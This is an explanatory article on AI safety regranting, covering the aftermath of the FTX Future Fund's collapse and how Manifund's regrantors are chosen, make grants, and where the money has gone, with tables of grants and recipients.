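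People who had already received their money risked having to return it. When an American company goes bankrupt, the court can order people to return payments it made beforehand, known as a clawback, so that its creditors get more. This is easiest for payments made in the last 90 days, in this case after about 13 August, but FTX's new managers had two years to file claims. In February 2023 they asked everyone who had received contributions from FTX to return the money by the end of the month, and threatened legal action. Mark Felger, a lawyer contacted by about a dozen grantees, told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

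Organisations made large repayments. The University of Toronto prepared to return almost $500,000, according to Brownell's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K*. The American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that houses several effective altruist projects, asked the court to approve a settlement of $22.5 million. According to *Habryka's Quick takes*, that was everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

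An organisation that passes on a donor's money can end up repaying it after giving it away. GiveWell, which recommends global health and poverty charities, received money from FTX only indirectly. FTX paid the New Ventures Fund, which gave GiveWell $1.5 million. GiveWell had already passed this on to charities when FTX's managers sought repayment from both organisations. In May 2024, GiveWell returned $625,000 from its own funds, which also protected the charities from claims.

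Most individual grantees seem to have avoided lawsuits to recover their grants. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that the deadline for suing had passed in November 2024. A grantee was probably safe unless FTX's managers had already sued or the grantee had agreed to extend the deadline. A commenter from New Zealand said the courts there might allow six years, but doubted that anyone would hire lawyers abroad to recover one person's salary.

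Some grantees wanted to give the money back anyway. Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, had received $33,000 through a regrantor in the summer of 2022 to find or train research analysts, and had spent about 80 percent of it when FTX failed. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, she argued that grantees should keep what they had earned or spent in good faith, including the cost of moving home after a cancelled job, and give up the rest. Her regrantor had told her before the bankruptcy that she could use the remainder for anything reasonable, but she decided that spending it on another project would reward the theft. After FTX's managers ignored her emails for months, she planned to donate the remainder to a network of American food banks.

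Open Philanthropy covered part of the gap. Its call for applications, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, was open to people whom the Fund had left unpaid and to people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, less than five grants of the size Kettnaker lost. It supported affected organisations separately. Open Philanthropy also warned, in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, that it would have to fund a smaller share of projects because more were asking for its money.

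None of this is evidence that regrantors chose badly, because the fraud took place at the company that supplied the money, and people the staff had picked lost their grants too. More than 100 people could choose grants, but the money all came from one source, so one bankruptcy stopped them all on the same day. The failure was probably also harder on the typical regrant recipient than on an established charity. Two thirds of regrants were under $50,000, many of them for individuals, who are less likely to have reserves or a lawyer.

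The collapse also made the trial hard to evaluate. If a project from the spring of 2022 came to nothing, the regrantor may have misjudged it, or the grantee may have lost the second half of the money. The Fund's own measure of success was whether its staff later backed what a regrantor had started, and that measure became useless once the staff had no money to give.

### Looking back in 2026

The trial became relevant again when several new funders appeared in AI safety. In a LessWrong post on 23 November, *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) wrote that the field might be returning to "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". Young set the fraud aside and asked what mistakes the grantmakers and the people around them had made, which grants had done the most harm, and what Lightcone Commons, the new shared funding platform, could do better.

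Austin Chen of Manifund answered that the major errors were "errors of omission not commission", and wondered whether keeping the regrantors' names secret had been wise. Chen didn't list the omissions, but they may have been missed grants, since over half of the regrantors had given nothing by June and about half of the money was still uncommitted in September. This is hard to check because nobody kept a list of good projects that regrantors passed over. Chen also runs a programme based on the Future Fund's, and so has an interest in the view that the Future Fund should have done more.

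Young was more worried about personal relationships. Young had heard that groups of friends put on a show for regrantors, and that at least one regrantor funded people because they were attractive. These reports are second-hand and include no names or amounts. The Fund's staff had also thought in June 2022 that quarrels and bad grants were rarer than they'd feared. But staff who spent three days reviewing a recommendation could easily miss an attraction that the regrantor hadn't disclosed. Neither Young nor Chen named a harmful grant, but Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, and Chen suggested an "AI safety court" that would hear allegations and publish its reasoning.

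Young also thought that the field should have investigated its donors, and that Coefficient Giving should have paid for inquiries into Bankman-Fried and its own main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, however awkward that would have been. After the team's resignation, a commenter from Lightcone, which had itself taken a Future Fund grant, wrote that almost every effective altruism leader they had asked had told them to assume that Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. None of those leaders had expected large-scale fraud, and many were afraid that he would retaliate if he learned who had talked. Regrantors had no part in checking where their budgets came from. Young invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for money to do such inquiries, and asked whether its funders would listen to the findings.

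## Who becomes a regrantor, and how do they pick projects?

More than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants when it published its results. Manifund has far fewer budgets to hand out, and in 2025 it said that choosing who gets them was the most important decision it and its donors face. Anyone can apply to be a regrantor, and Manifund's staff also invite people.

### What Manifund looks for

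Manifund looked for taste, dealflow or hustle, and preferably more than one of them, when it listed the regrantors it wanted for 2026. Taste means judging people and projects well. Hustle seems to mean what Manifund had earlier called capacity, the time and will to look for grants, approach people and follow up.

Manifund compares a regrantor's taste to the skill of an angel investor, someone who invests in very young companies. In both roles, a good record means having made good choices early. Manifund also repeats the standard advice for start-up investors to "fund people, not projects".

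*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, which offers advice to new grantmakers in general, uses a numerical example to explain why dealflow matters. If $1 million would otherwise go to an ordinary project, a grantmaker who finds a new project ten times as good and moves the money there adds $9 million worth of good. A grantmaker who picks out a project 1.5 times as good adds $500,000 worth. The example doesn't account for how rarely anyone finds a project ten times as good.

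In 2025 Manifund also wanted its regrantors to cover different cities, subjects and AI companies, because people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind hear about different projects. It mostly avoided choosing existing grantmakers, but made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, partly because he could use the budget for grants that Longview might not want to endorse publicly.

Manifund has since relaxed that policy. For 2026 it is inviting grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic, reasoning that they come across projects that are too small, too strange or too far off topic for their employers. A Coefficient grantmaker with a Manifund budget may fund projects that Coefficient can't, but is less likely to find people Coefficient has never heard of, as regrantors are usually expected to do.

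### How the pool has changed

The 2023 programme began with 14 regrantors. According to Manifund, the anonymous donor nominated those with $400,000 budgets, and its staff chose those with $50,000. The regrantors came from Anthropic, OpenAI, the Center for AI Safety, MATS and several smaller organisations. Manifund didn't require experience and thought it might favour people who had little, since senior grantmakers could probably find money elsewhere.

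Austin Chen and Rachel Weinberg also gave themselves budgets of $50,000 each, together about 5 percent of the money in the round. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg was young, had no record as a grantmaker and was Chen's girlfriend. Chen replied that they had just married, and that they needed to make real grants to build a good site for regrantors. Weinberg agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but said that using the site had already led her to fix many small problems with it. She had also told the main donor in advance. Other commenters thought $10,000 would have been enough for testing, but Chen answered that this might pay for only one grant.

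Another commenter complained that the regrantors' networks were too alike, and that nobody seemed to come from Africa or Latin America. Weinberg conceded that the group was heavily American and had few people even from Britain. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that it had "basically no effect" on what he funded. He thought variety in what regrantors knew mattered more. Chen reported in Manifund's *What we're funding week 1* that, a week after the launch, Manifund had received 15 applications and accepted two applicants. They were Renan Araujo, who had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America, and Joel Becker, who had a large network in effective altruism and had made more profit than any other forecaster on Manifold.

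Manifund initially announced ten regrantors for 2025. Several had first come to Manifund as grantees. The last column shows how many grants each regrantor made in the 2025 cycle, according to Manifund's dashboard.

| Regrantor | Where they worked when announced | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | 22 |
| Joel Becker | METR, which measures AI abilities | 11 |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research | 10 |
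| Gavin Leech | Arb | 9 |
| Thomas Larsen | AI Futures Project | 5 |
| Lauren Mangla | Constellation | 4 |
| Richard Ngo | Independent | 3 |
| Lisa Thiergart | SL5 Task Force | 0 |
| Aidan O'Gara | Longview | 0 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | Mechanize | 0 |

Three of the ten made no grants in five quarters, though it isn't clear that all three received a budget. The ten made 64 of the cycle's 146 grants. Of the other 82, Ryan Kidd made 38 and Chen made 30.

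The 2026 list is much longer, with 34 names, and Manifund warns that it is "not a list of people who've agreed". Many have said yes, but Manifund hasn't published which ones.

| Kind of person | Names | Examples | Why Manifund wants them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past regrantors | 8 | Becker, Kidd, Leech | Their earlier grants looked good |
| Others with good records | 4 | Matt Putz, Linchuan Zhang | They have made good calls before |
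| AI company staff | 6 | Nanda, Evan Hubinger | They know things outsiders don't |
| Investors | 2 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Picking companies is a similar skill |
| Founders and past grantees | 4 | Rob Long, Jesse Hoogland | They can recognise other good founders |
| Policy and advocacy | 5 | Nathan Calvin, Oscar Delaney | Past grants were mostly technical |
| People with unusual networks | 1 | Noah Birnbaum, a student on leave | They reach other fields or age groups |
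| People with original views on AI | 4 | Ngo, Oliver Habryka | They would fund different things |

If Manifund raises $2 million, it would like to give each regrantor on the list $50,000, a total of $1.7 million. Some are active regardless of what happens to the list. In late November 2026, for example, Becker had about $99,000 left to give and Nanda had $69,000. Manifund admits that having only one entry under unusual networks is a weakness, and it resembles the complaint from 2023.

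Many AI company staff are now rich enough to give their own money, and Manifund would like them to fund part of their own regranting budgets while it handles the payments and legal work. It tried this with the researcher Leo Gao, who had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical work, according to early reports. In Manifund's announcement, Gao asked for "unusual ambitious ideas" and said he was tired of the language of academic grant applications. Manifund has a separate offer for anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026. People who give away only their own money are donors using Manifund's site rather than regrantors, because nobody is delegating a decision to them.

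### Time, pay and larger budgets

Manifund asks for at least five hours a month for meeting people, looking into projects, writing up grants and helping grantees afterwards. Becker's first round took longer. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as joel bkr, he estimated that it would have taken about 59 hours over five months, with a range of 42 to 85, without the extra time he chose to spend for fun and practice. That is nearly 12 hours a month. He gave away about $51,000 in total, or roughly $860 for each of the 59 hours. Coefficient expects its new grantmakers to direct about 17 times as much per hour, though Becker's time cost the donor nothing.

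Manifund's regrantors were all volunteers in 2023, unlike the Future Fund's, who were paid. Chen said that he and Weinberg had debated paying by the grant, by the hour or by commission. They suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives and looked bad, so they decided to launch first and revisit pay later. A commenter who had worked at the Long-Term Future Fund called grantmaking "tough work" and wanted Manifund to pay for it once the sums grew. He suggested letting regrantors set their own fee, perhaps 5 percent, which donors could consider when choosing between them. At that rate, a regrantor who spent 60 hours a year on a $100,000 budget would earn about $83 an hour. The announcements for 2025 and 2026 don't mention pay, so regrantors are presumably still volunteers.

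Regrantors can earn a larger budget. In Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, written during the first round, the staff proposed raising the budgets of regrantors who did well, both to encourage good grants and to quantify each person's record. The basic plan for 2026 also works this way. Regrantors start with $100,000, and those "who are making exciting grants" get more.

Becker's budget grew the most visibly. According to his Manifund profile, he received $50,000 in 2023 and $100,000 in 2025, followed by two more payments of $50,000. After that ran out, Manifund added $150,000 in April 2026, and he gave nearly all of it to one research group the same month. Nanda started with $250,000 in 2024, and Manifund's *AI Safety Regranting* lists his 2025 budget as $350,000.

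Donors can reward regrantors as well. A donor group represented by Guillem Lajara planned to choose a regrantor every three or four months based on recent grants and track records, and had picked Nanda for its first cycle.

Manifund compares this system to a prediction market, in which good forecasters win money and so have more influence on later prices. The comparison is generous, because a prediction market pays out after the event has happened, while Manifund usually has to decide whether to top up a regrantor's budget before anyone knows whether the grants worked. The decision therefore depends on how good the regrantor's choices look to the staff, and some excellent choices won't look good for years.

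### What Becker learned

Becker wrote the fullest account of the job in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, after making grants to eight people and projects in the second half of 2023. He expected his large network to be his advantage. He had no serious expertise in any one area, but he had run a selective fellowship and thought he could choose grantees the same way, by asking people he knew for names and picking the best.

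It mostly didn't work. Only one of Becker's eight grants, to the group Good Ancestors Policy, came from asking his network, and only one other, to Rob Long, came from something he would have known without being a regrantor. Becker guessed at several reasons. He had met few people in person that year, and he came to think that conversations produce more leads than contacts do. His friends weren't used to thinking up projects for someone else to fund. And part of a $50,000 budget was too little to pay for the best kind of suggestion, that a particular person should start a particular organisation.

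He was happier with his strategy of helping the whole funding system rather than getting the best return on his own grants. He looked for projects that were too small, too political or too obscure for other funders, and he persuaded three people to ask for money who otherwise wouldn't have. He left projects to others when he lacked the technical knowledge to judge them. For example, he was excited about a proposal by the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan but didn't fund it, and more expert regrantors did.

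Becker also made small early grants to break up "funder chicken", a standoff in which each funder delays, hoping another will pay. Chen had seen this happen with Apollo Research and Timaeus, which everyone thought were obviously good but nobody wanted to fund from their own budget. A regrantor who gives $2,500 commits very little money but shows other funders that one person has looked at the project and is interested.

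The responsibility changed how he gave. He had treated choosing charities as a hobby, but now a project might not happen if he said no, and his professional peers could read his reasons. He decided to stop his own recurring donations and give larger sums less often, with more thought.

As evidence of his good judgment, Becker noted that he was the first donor to nearly all his grantees and that most later raised significant money elsewhere. That is encouraging, but he also said that other regrantors agreed with or deferred to his reasoning on four of the projects, so the later funders weren't all judging independently.

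In his comments on the Forum, he was less sure of the model. He thought his returns had fallen sharply after the first $10,000 or so, although the later grants were still worth making. He had known from the first day that he wanted to fund Long, but after that, he wrote, a bet on him became "a bet on my taste, not a bet on my private information". He also said he could comfortably have given away more than $400,000 in the same five months. He would have been choosing carefully among projects that other people could see too, so this is compatible with his point about taste. He doubted that most regrantors had $200,000 or more of productive grants to make each year, and thought it a bad sign that three well-known organisations had received over 30 percent of the money.

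### How regrantors judge a project

Working with someone is the easiest way to get the private information that Becker ran out of. Hubinger mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS before backing Hoogland's team, which became Timaeus. Nanda also mentors researchers there, and his grants include $16,047 for four MATS scholars who needed computing power before a conference deadline.

Regrantors who lack such knowledge rely on the judgment of people who have it. Marcus Abramovitch, a former professional poker player and chemistry PhD student, was running a cryptocurrency fund in 2023. He gave half of his first $50,000 to Joseph Bloom, who studies the inner workings of AI models. The first reason he listed was that Bloom was Nanda's top choice among applicants to another funding network. Abramovitch wrote that he wasn't equipped to judge the theory behind Timaeus's research, but he backed the team because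 he thought its members were smart, explained themselves well and cost little.

When regrantors rely on each other's judgment, support for a project can look broader than it is. Abramovitch completed the funding for Chan's proposal after seeing that Nanda and Hubinger had both endorsed it. He had also looked into it himself and briefly met Chan, but a donor who treated the three approvals as independent would count some of the same evidence more than once.

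Abramovitch usually talks to applicants for 45 minutes to two hours before he decides. He finds calls most useful for judging whether someone thinks clearly. After a 45-minute call with Krishna Patel, who wanted to isolate a language model's knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, he gave her the last $24,110 in his account. In 2023 he gave $15,000 to Lisa Thiergart's project on steering AI models with data from brain recordings, and described it as "far more of a bet on the people than on the project". Months later the project still hadn't raised the minimum it needed to begin and the money was sitting in her account, but he remained confident in her.

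Regrantors also ask why nobody else has funded a project. Other funders may have turned it down because they noticed a flaw, and a regrantor who funds whatever is left over will end up with a lot of bad projects. Nanda considered this when he funded a fellowship for AI bloggers, and concluded that the project had fallen into a gap between funders. Becker thought philanthropists hadn't funded ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, because they knew little about the country and found it politically awkward. Abramovitch gave Apollo Research $9,999 even though he couldn't understand why larger funders didn't fund it in full. He guessed that they were afraid of creating another company that would speed up AI, or were saving their money.

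These four rationales rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Regrantor | Project | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Fellowship for AI bloggers | $60,000 | It had fallen between funders, so its lack of money wasn't a bad sign |
| Thomas Larsen | Research on how AI systems should treat others that they can never contact | $40,000 | Several people he trusted on the subject all spoke well of the team |
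| Marcus Abramovitch | A study of how features interact inside language models | $8,500 | He knew the researcher was very smart and doubted that others would notice |
| Marcus Abramovitch | Short AI safety videos for TikTok | Nothing | He thought other people could do the work for much less |

Such explanations can make decisions look more orderly than they were. Abramovitch wrote up the $8,500 grant some time after making it. He said he chose $16,650 for a study of how the public responds to effective altruist ideas because it was all he had left. Hobbhahn gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, though he said he had meant to fund individuals who study whether AI models scheme against their users.

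A regrantor can have better evidence for a second grant than for the first. Becker gave AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, $20,000 in July 2025, another $20,000 in October and about $32,000 in December. In January 2026 he gave $41,000 to a researcher who was moving into AI safety and wanted to study how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The researcher reported in Manifund's *What this grant produced* that one line of work came to nothing, while the other led to a published comparison with ten security professionals and to Lyptus, a new research group in Australia. Becker then gave Lyptus the $150,000 that Manifund had added to his budget in April. He said that his colleagues had influenced him heavily, but by then he could also look at finished work.

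Donors' wishes loosely limit what regrantors can fund. In 2023 Abramovitch thought a project to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter was extremely good value, but he gave it only $1, to draw attention to it, because the donor had meant the money for protecting humanity's long-term future. In 2025 he gave $7,500 for videos about free speech in Britain, arguing that free speech helps humanity find good values in the long run.

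### A project they disagreed about

Regrantors rarely explain a refusal in detail, but one did for a TikTok project. In August 2025 the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi posted *Grow an AI safety TikTok channel to reach tens of millions*, asking for $40,000 to spend 20 weeks choosing and editing clips from interviews about AI. His clips had received 1.3 million views in the previous four weeks, and he expected between 6.5 and 10 million by the end of the year. He estimated that the project would cost about $4 per thousand views at best, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertising.

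Abramovitch asked whether posting one to three clips a day was really a full-time job worth $100,000 a year. Trazzi answered that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts for good material and two or three more editing. Abramovitch still declined, because he thought students or people in poorer countries could achieve four or five times as much for the same money. Trazzi objected that a replacement would need months to build an audience and might well fail. Another video producer supported him, saying Trazzi's channel was already doing better than nearly all others.

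Nanda asked what messages the videos would convey, and later gave $8,000. Chen gave about $2,000, unsure that clips of other people's interviews did much good but believing that reasonable people could disagree and that Manifund should let enthusiasts try things. Abramovitch's doubts might have led a committee that averaged its members' scores to reject the project, but on Manifund they only meant that Trazzi had one fewer donor.

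The channel did much better than Trazzi had forecast, with 5 million views in the first four weeks. At $2,000 a week, that is $1.60 per thousand views. More than a million of the views came from a single clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The views show that Trazzi could find an audience, but they don't settle Abramovitch's point about cheaper labour or Chen's about whether the videos change anything. One commenter noticed that some of the most popular clips barely touched on safety.

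### Busy experts or juniors with time

Manifund's first regrantors were slow to spend, and Chen first guessed that this was because they were "busy people". He and Weinberg held an online evening session for regrantors to write up their grants together. Two years later, when Richardson reviewed three grants that had suited the programme poorly, Chen noticed that all three were for $100,000 or more, went to organisations that already had money, and were each made by a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor. Giving $200,000 to a well-known group takes much less time than finding ten unknown researchers.

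Chen still defended busy regrantors. They are usually busy because they are competent and well connected, and famous names make it easier for Manifund to raise money. Easier fundraising helps the programme more than it helps any grantee, and Chen didn't want to give it too much weight.

Junior regrantors have more time, and the work can help their careers. Becker had a $50,000 budget in 2023, then got a job at METR and later one at Anthropic. Manifund counts this as a benefit of regranting, although he might have done as well without it. But juniors lack private information, and the best evidence is Becker's own account that he had time to spare and still ran short of it after a single grant.

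Who regrantors meet through their work may matter more than how much free time they have. Kidd runs a large training programme and made more grants than anyone else in the 2025 cycle, none of them above $20,000. Many paid for small things, such as a student's trip to a conference, that he would hear about through his job anyway. Nanda, who leads a research team and mentors on the side, made 22 grants. Neither has much free time, but both regularly meet people at the start of their careers who need a few thousand dollars. A company executive or a well-known investor may judge projects just as well but seldom meet anyone who needs so little.

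## Where has Manifund's regranting money gone?

Most of Manifund's regrants are small, but most of the money goes to a few large projects. Manifund's public dashboard lists every regrant. In a July 2026 copy, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects since 2023, worth $5.1 million. The dashboard counts each payment by a regrantor as a grant, so a project backed by five regrantors appears as at least five grants.

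| Programme year | Regranted | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | $3.1M | 185 | $17,000 |
| 2025 (April 2025 to June 2026) | $2.0M | 146 | $14,000 |
| Total | $5.1M | 331 | $15,000 |

The first two years appear together because the July copy has full details only for the 2025 cycle. According to Manifund's review of 2023, grants that year totaled $2.01 million, all but $95,000 of it from regrantors. That leaves about $1.2 million for the 15 months from January 2024 to March 2025, though a few grants made around New Year could change that figure slightly.

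Regranting at Manifund hasn't grown along with the rest of the field. Regrantors gave $1.9 million within about six months of the 2023 launch, but took 15 months to give $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. Only $1.1 million of that $2.0 million went out before the end of December 2025, so comparing the full amount with other funders' 2025 totals overstates the size of regranting. Donors of all kinds gave about $5.9 million through Manifund in 2025, and regrants from April onwards made up about a fifth of that.

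### The first round

In 2023, the five regrantors with the largest budgets shared $1.4 million from the main donor. Another 11 shared $400,000, which Manifund took mostly from a general grant it had received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund hoped that good grants would persuade other people to add to regrantors' budgets, but individuals who gave through the site mostly preferred to pick projects themselves.

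Three recipients got $878,000 between them, nearly half of what regrantors gave that year. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the largest sum, $400,000 in two equal payments, to researchers at MATS whose mentor, Ethan Perez, later became a regrantor. The money was mainly for computing power. According to Manifund, Apollo Research received $335,000 from three regrantors and Timaeus received $143,000 from four.

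Regrantors initiated only 16 grants in 2023, although 54 projects received funding. They found many of the others through Manifund's open call, which attracted 150 proposals. Chen spent half of his budget on projects that applied through the call.

Much of the large regrantors' $1.4 million was still unspent a few weeks before the end of the year. Three of them then made a rush of recommendations that exceeded the remaining budget, so Manifund had to reject two grants it would normally have approved. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. There was no such rush in the 2025 cycle, when regrantors gave about $480,000 in the first three months and $261,000 in the last three.

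### Grant sizes in the 2025 cycle

The mean grant in the 2025 cycle was about $13,600, but the median was about $6,500. Of the 146 grants, 82 (56 percent) were under $10,000, and these made up 13 percent of the money. The four largest made up 25 percent. Three of them were for $100,000 or more and the fourth was for $99,980, according to Manifund's *Joel Becker* page, which lists his grants.

The Future Fund's regranting money was more concentrated in large grants than Manifund's. The Future Fund's largest 7 percent of regrants made up about three quarters of the money, while Manifund's largest 7 percent, those of $50,000 or more, made up 43 percent.

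Some grants were so small that a foundation grantmaker could hardly justify spending an hour on them. Ryan Kidd gave $502 towards a researcher's trip from China to a conference on controlling AI systems, and $600 for someone to present a poster in Tokyo. Neel Nanda spent $501 on AI safety books for people who might go on to do important work.

Kidd and Chen pulled the median grant down by making 68 of the 146 grants with only 15 percent of the money. The median grant from everyone else was $10,000. Nanda gave the most, about $450,000, and Becker gave $351,000. Together, Nanda and Becker gave two fifths of the total, so the cycle's results will depend heavily on their judgment.

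Excluding two regrantors who gave $100 each, eight of the remaining 12 also put roughly 40 percent or more of their money into a single project. Richard Ngo, for example, gave $100,000 of his $120,000 to the research organisation Apart.

### The largest recipients

Eight projects received $1.11 million, or 56 percent of the money.

| Project | Regranted | Regrantors | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
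| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Joel Becker, $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 |
| Film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Joel Becker, $72,000 |
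| Research on how AI should treat others it can never contact | $80,000 | 3 | Thomas Larsen, $40,000 |
| Asterisk's fellowship for AI bloggers | $70,000 | 2 | Neel Nanda, $60,000 |

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, including the risk of a small group using AI to seize power. Nanda asked it to apply. It wanted to hire at least three researchers, and possibly more if it raised enough money. All five regrants arrived in February 2026 and made up nearly a fifth of the cycle's spending.

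Large funders already knew about Forethought before the regrants. It had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated it and recommended it to donors. A Longview programme officer supplied a testimonial for the application. The regrants added about 7 percent to the $5.2 million. They may still have paid for good work, since a recommendation doesn't guarantee that donors will fill the budget, and Bates thought Forethought was somewhat short of money.

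Becker's support for Lyptus Research, a new Australian group, is much closer to what people usually mean by a regrant. In *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, the team reported that it was out of money and asked for $100,000, including $50,000 for two months' pay for three people and $20,000 for back pay. The team planned to use the time to register as a charity and prepare larger applications. It argued that Australia has plenty of technical talent but few organisations to employ it.

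Becker thought Lyptus was asking for too little and wasting time on repeated fundraising. He told its founder, Sean Peters, that discussion should start at around $500,000, though he wasn't promising to pay that much. Peters drew up plans for $300,000 and $600,000. Becker gave Lyptus the rest of his budget and contacted other funders.

The dashboard understates Becker's support for Peters because it lists two earlier grants as separate projects. Becker had already given $32,000 for Peters's move into AI safety and $41,000 for the first study. With those grants included, Lyptus and its founder received $223,000, nearly two thirds of what Becker gave in the cycle. The eight largest recipients' share of all the money also rises to 60 percent.

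Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue, was well established, but Mangla and Larsen both wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. Manifund tells regrantors that a large funder sometimes sees a good opportunity but can't support it because of the risk to its reputation. A regrant to Lightcone is therefore easier to defend than one to an equally established organisation that the large funders like. Other donors gave Lightcone another $103,000 through the site.

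Apart Research, which trains people from more than 26 countries to do AI safety research, appealed for urgent support because its funding was due to run out in June 2025. It raised $135,000 through Manifund, including $115,000 from four regrantors. Ngo gave most of this, while Kidd gave $10,000, Leech gave $5,000 and Nuño Sempere gave $50.

### What kinds of work the money paid for

A rough sort of the 88 projects by their main purpose gives these totals for the 2025 cycle:

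| Type of work | Regranted | Share | Largest project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research and tools | $640,000 | 32% | Lyptus Research |
| Governance and strategy | $435,000 | 22% | Forethought |
| Field-building (training, events and support for people in the field) | $435,000 | 22% | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Media and public communication | $360,000 | 18% | Film about losing power to AI |
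| Research on others that AI can never contact | $80,000 | 4% | The same project |
| Other, such as animal welfare and organ donation | $30,000 | 2% | A project on how science works |

Some of these classifications are debatable. AI Digest counts as media here because of its explainers, but moving its $97,000 to governance and strategy would make that category almost as large as technical research. Manifund also warns that labels may be wrong in *Trace*, its database of AI safety grants from many funders, where AI does most of the sorting.

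Technical research took a much larger share in 2023. Manifund counted $1.57 million for technical AI safety that year, nearly four fifths of all grants, and only $112,000 for AI governance. These figures include some money from ordinary donors, and a project could count under more than one heading, but the change is too large for either to explain.

Forethought received $365,000 of the $435,000 that went to governance and strategy, so governance more broadly has gained less than the table suggests. The other projects shared about $70,000, including $15,000 for the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027* and $12,000 for an exchange programme focused on China. Manifund has good reason to want more policy experts among its 2026 regrantors.

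The media grants were unusually varied. Besides the film and the blogging fellowship, regrantors funded a musical, a documentary, TikTok clips and a YouTube channel about progress. Regrantors don't have to compare these projects with technical papers, which would be hard to do on any common scale.

### How this compares with Manifund's aims

When it announced the 2025 programme, Manifund described regrants as fast, small grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects. Counting each payment separately, about 86 of the 146 grants were in that range, and they accounted for 63 percent of the money. Another 54 were smaller and six were larger.

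Adding up all the regrants to each project gives a less flattering result:

| Total regranted to the project | Projects | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | 8 | $1.11M | 56% |
| $5,000 to $50,000 | 49 | $0.82M | 41% |
| Under $5,000 | 31 | $0.05M | 3% |

More than half of the projects were within the size range Manifund had in mind, but they received only about two fifths of the money. Manifund didn't set the range as a rule, and larger totals can still fit the programme's purpose. Lyptus, the film and the blogging fellowship were all new, and a regrantor who finds an excellent new project may be right to give it more than $50,000.

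Grants to established organisations fit less well with the aim of seeding early projects. Forethought, Lightcone, Apart, the AI research lab Transluce, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and the research organisation PIBBSS all had staff and other funders before these grants. Together they received $708,000, or 36 percent of the total. AI Digest and the team behind *AI 2027* were also already operating, and including them brings the figure to $820,000, or 41 percent.

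Manifund advised that larger funders are better placed to pay for organisations' yearly plans, but regrantors are free to ignore this. Donors who give to the programme to find unknown researchers should therefore expect a good part of their money to go to groups they could have found themselves.

Two or more regrantors backed 25 of the 88 projects, and those 25 received 64 percent of the money. Chen accounts for some of this overlap, because he approves projects as part of running the site and often adds a small sum of his own. Nine of the 25 would have had only one regrantor without him. The other 16, which had at least two regrantors besides Chen, received 52 percent of the total.

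The other 63 projects each had a single regrantor and, excluding Lyptus, received about $9,000 on average. Regrantors acting alone mostly made small grants, and large totals usually came from several regrantors funding the same project. But in seven of the eight largest projects, one regrantor supplied at least half of the regranted money.

### What the dashboard leaves out

The dashboard lists the grants regrantors made, but not the proposals they turned down. If a regrantor made ten grants, a donor can't tell whether they were the best of 200 proposals or the only ten the regrantor looked at. The dashboard also omits how long regrantors spent on each grant, so a donor can't tell whether a $500 travel grant took five minutes or an afternoon.

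The published record may also underrepresent sensitive work, because Manifund sends such projects to other funders. This could partly explain why governance work outside Forethought got so little.

The July copy also omits later grants. Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page shows that Nanda granted another $20,400 to two interpretability projects, which study how AI models work internally, about a month after the cycle ended. Both grants were close to the size Manifund had originally described.

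The most serious gap is that donors can't tell whether a project would have received the money anyway. The dashboard's "raised overall" figure for each of the largest projects includes only donations made through Manifund. Forethought's figure is $365,000, all of it from regrantors, so they look like its only funders. Donors have to open the application to learn about the other $5.2 million, and even then they can't tell whether one of Forethought's existing supporters would have paid for the extra researchers.

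## How well have the funded projects turned out?

Several of Manifund's early grantees have become prominent in AI safety, but most of the evidence about results comes from Manifund and the grantees. Manifund's staff have looked back over their regrants twice.

In 2025 Richardson, who had just joined Manifund, named three grants that suited the programme well and three that didn't, and described the judgments as "low-confidence, hot takes". The good fits were Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and Leech's shallow review. The poor fits were Epoch AI, the online magazine AI Frontiers and SaferAI, a French group that studies how to manage the risks of AI. Richardson judged fit mainly by whether a project was new, needed money quickly and might escape Open Philanthropy's notice, and whether the regrantor knew something that other funders didn't. A project could therefore do excellent work and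 still be a poor fit, and Austin Chen stressed that Manifund wasn't calling any of the three poor fits a bad grant.

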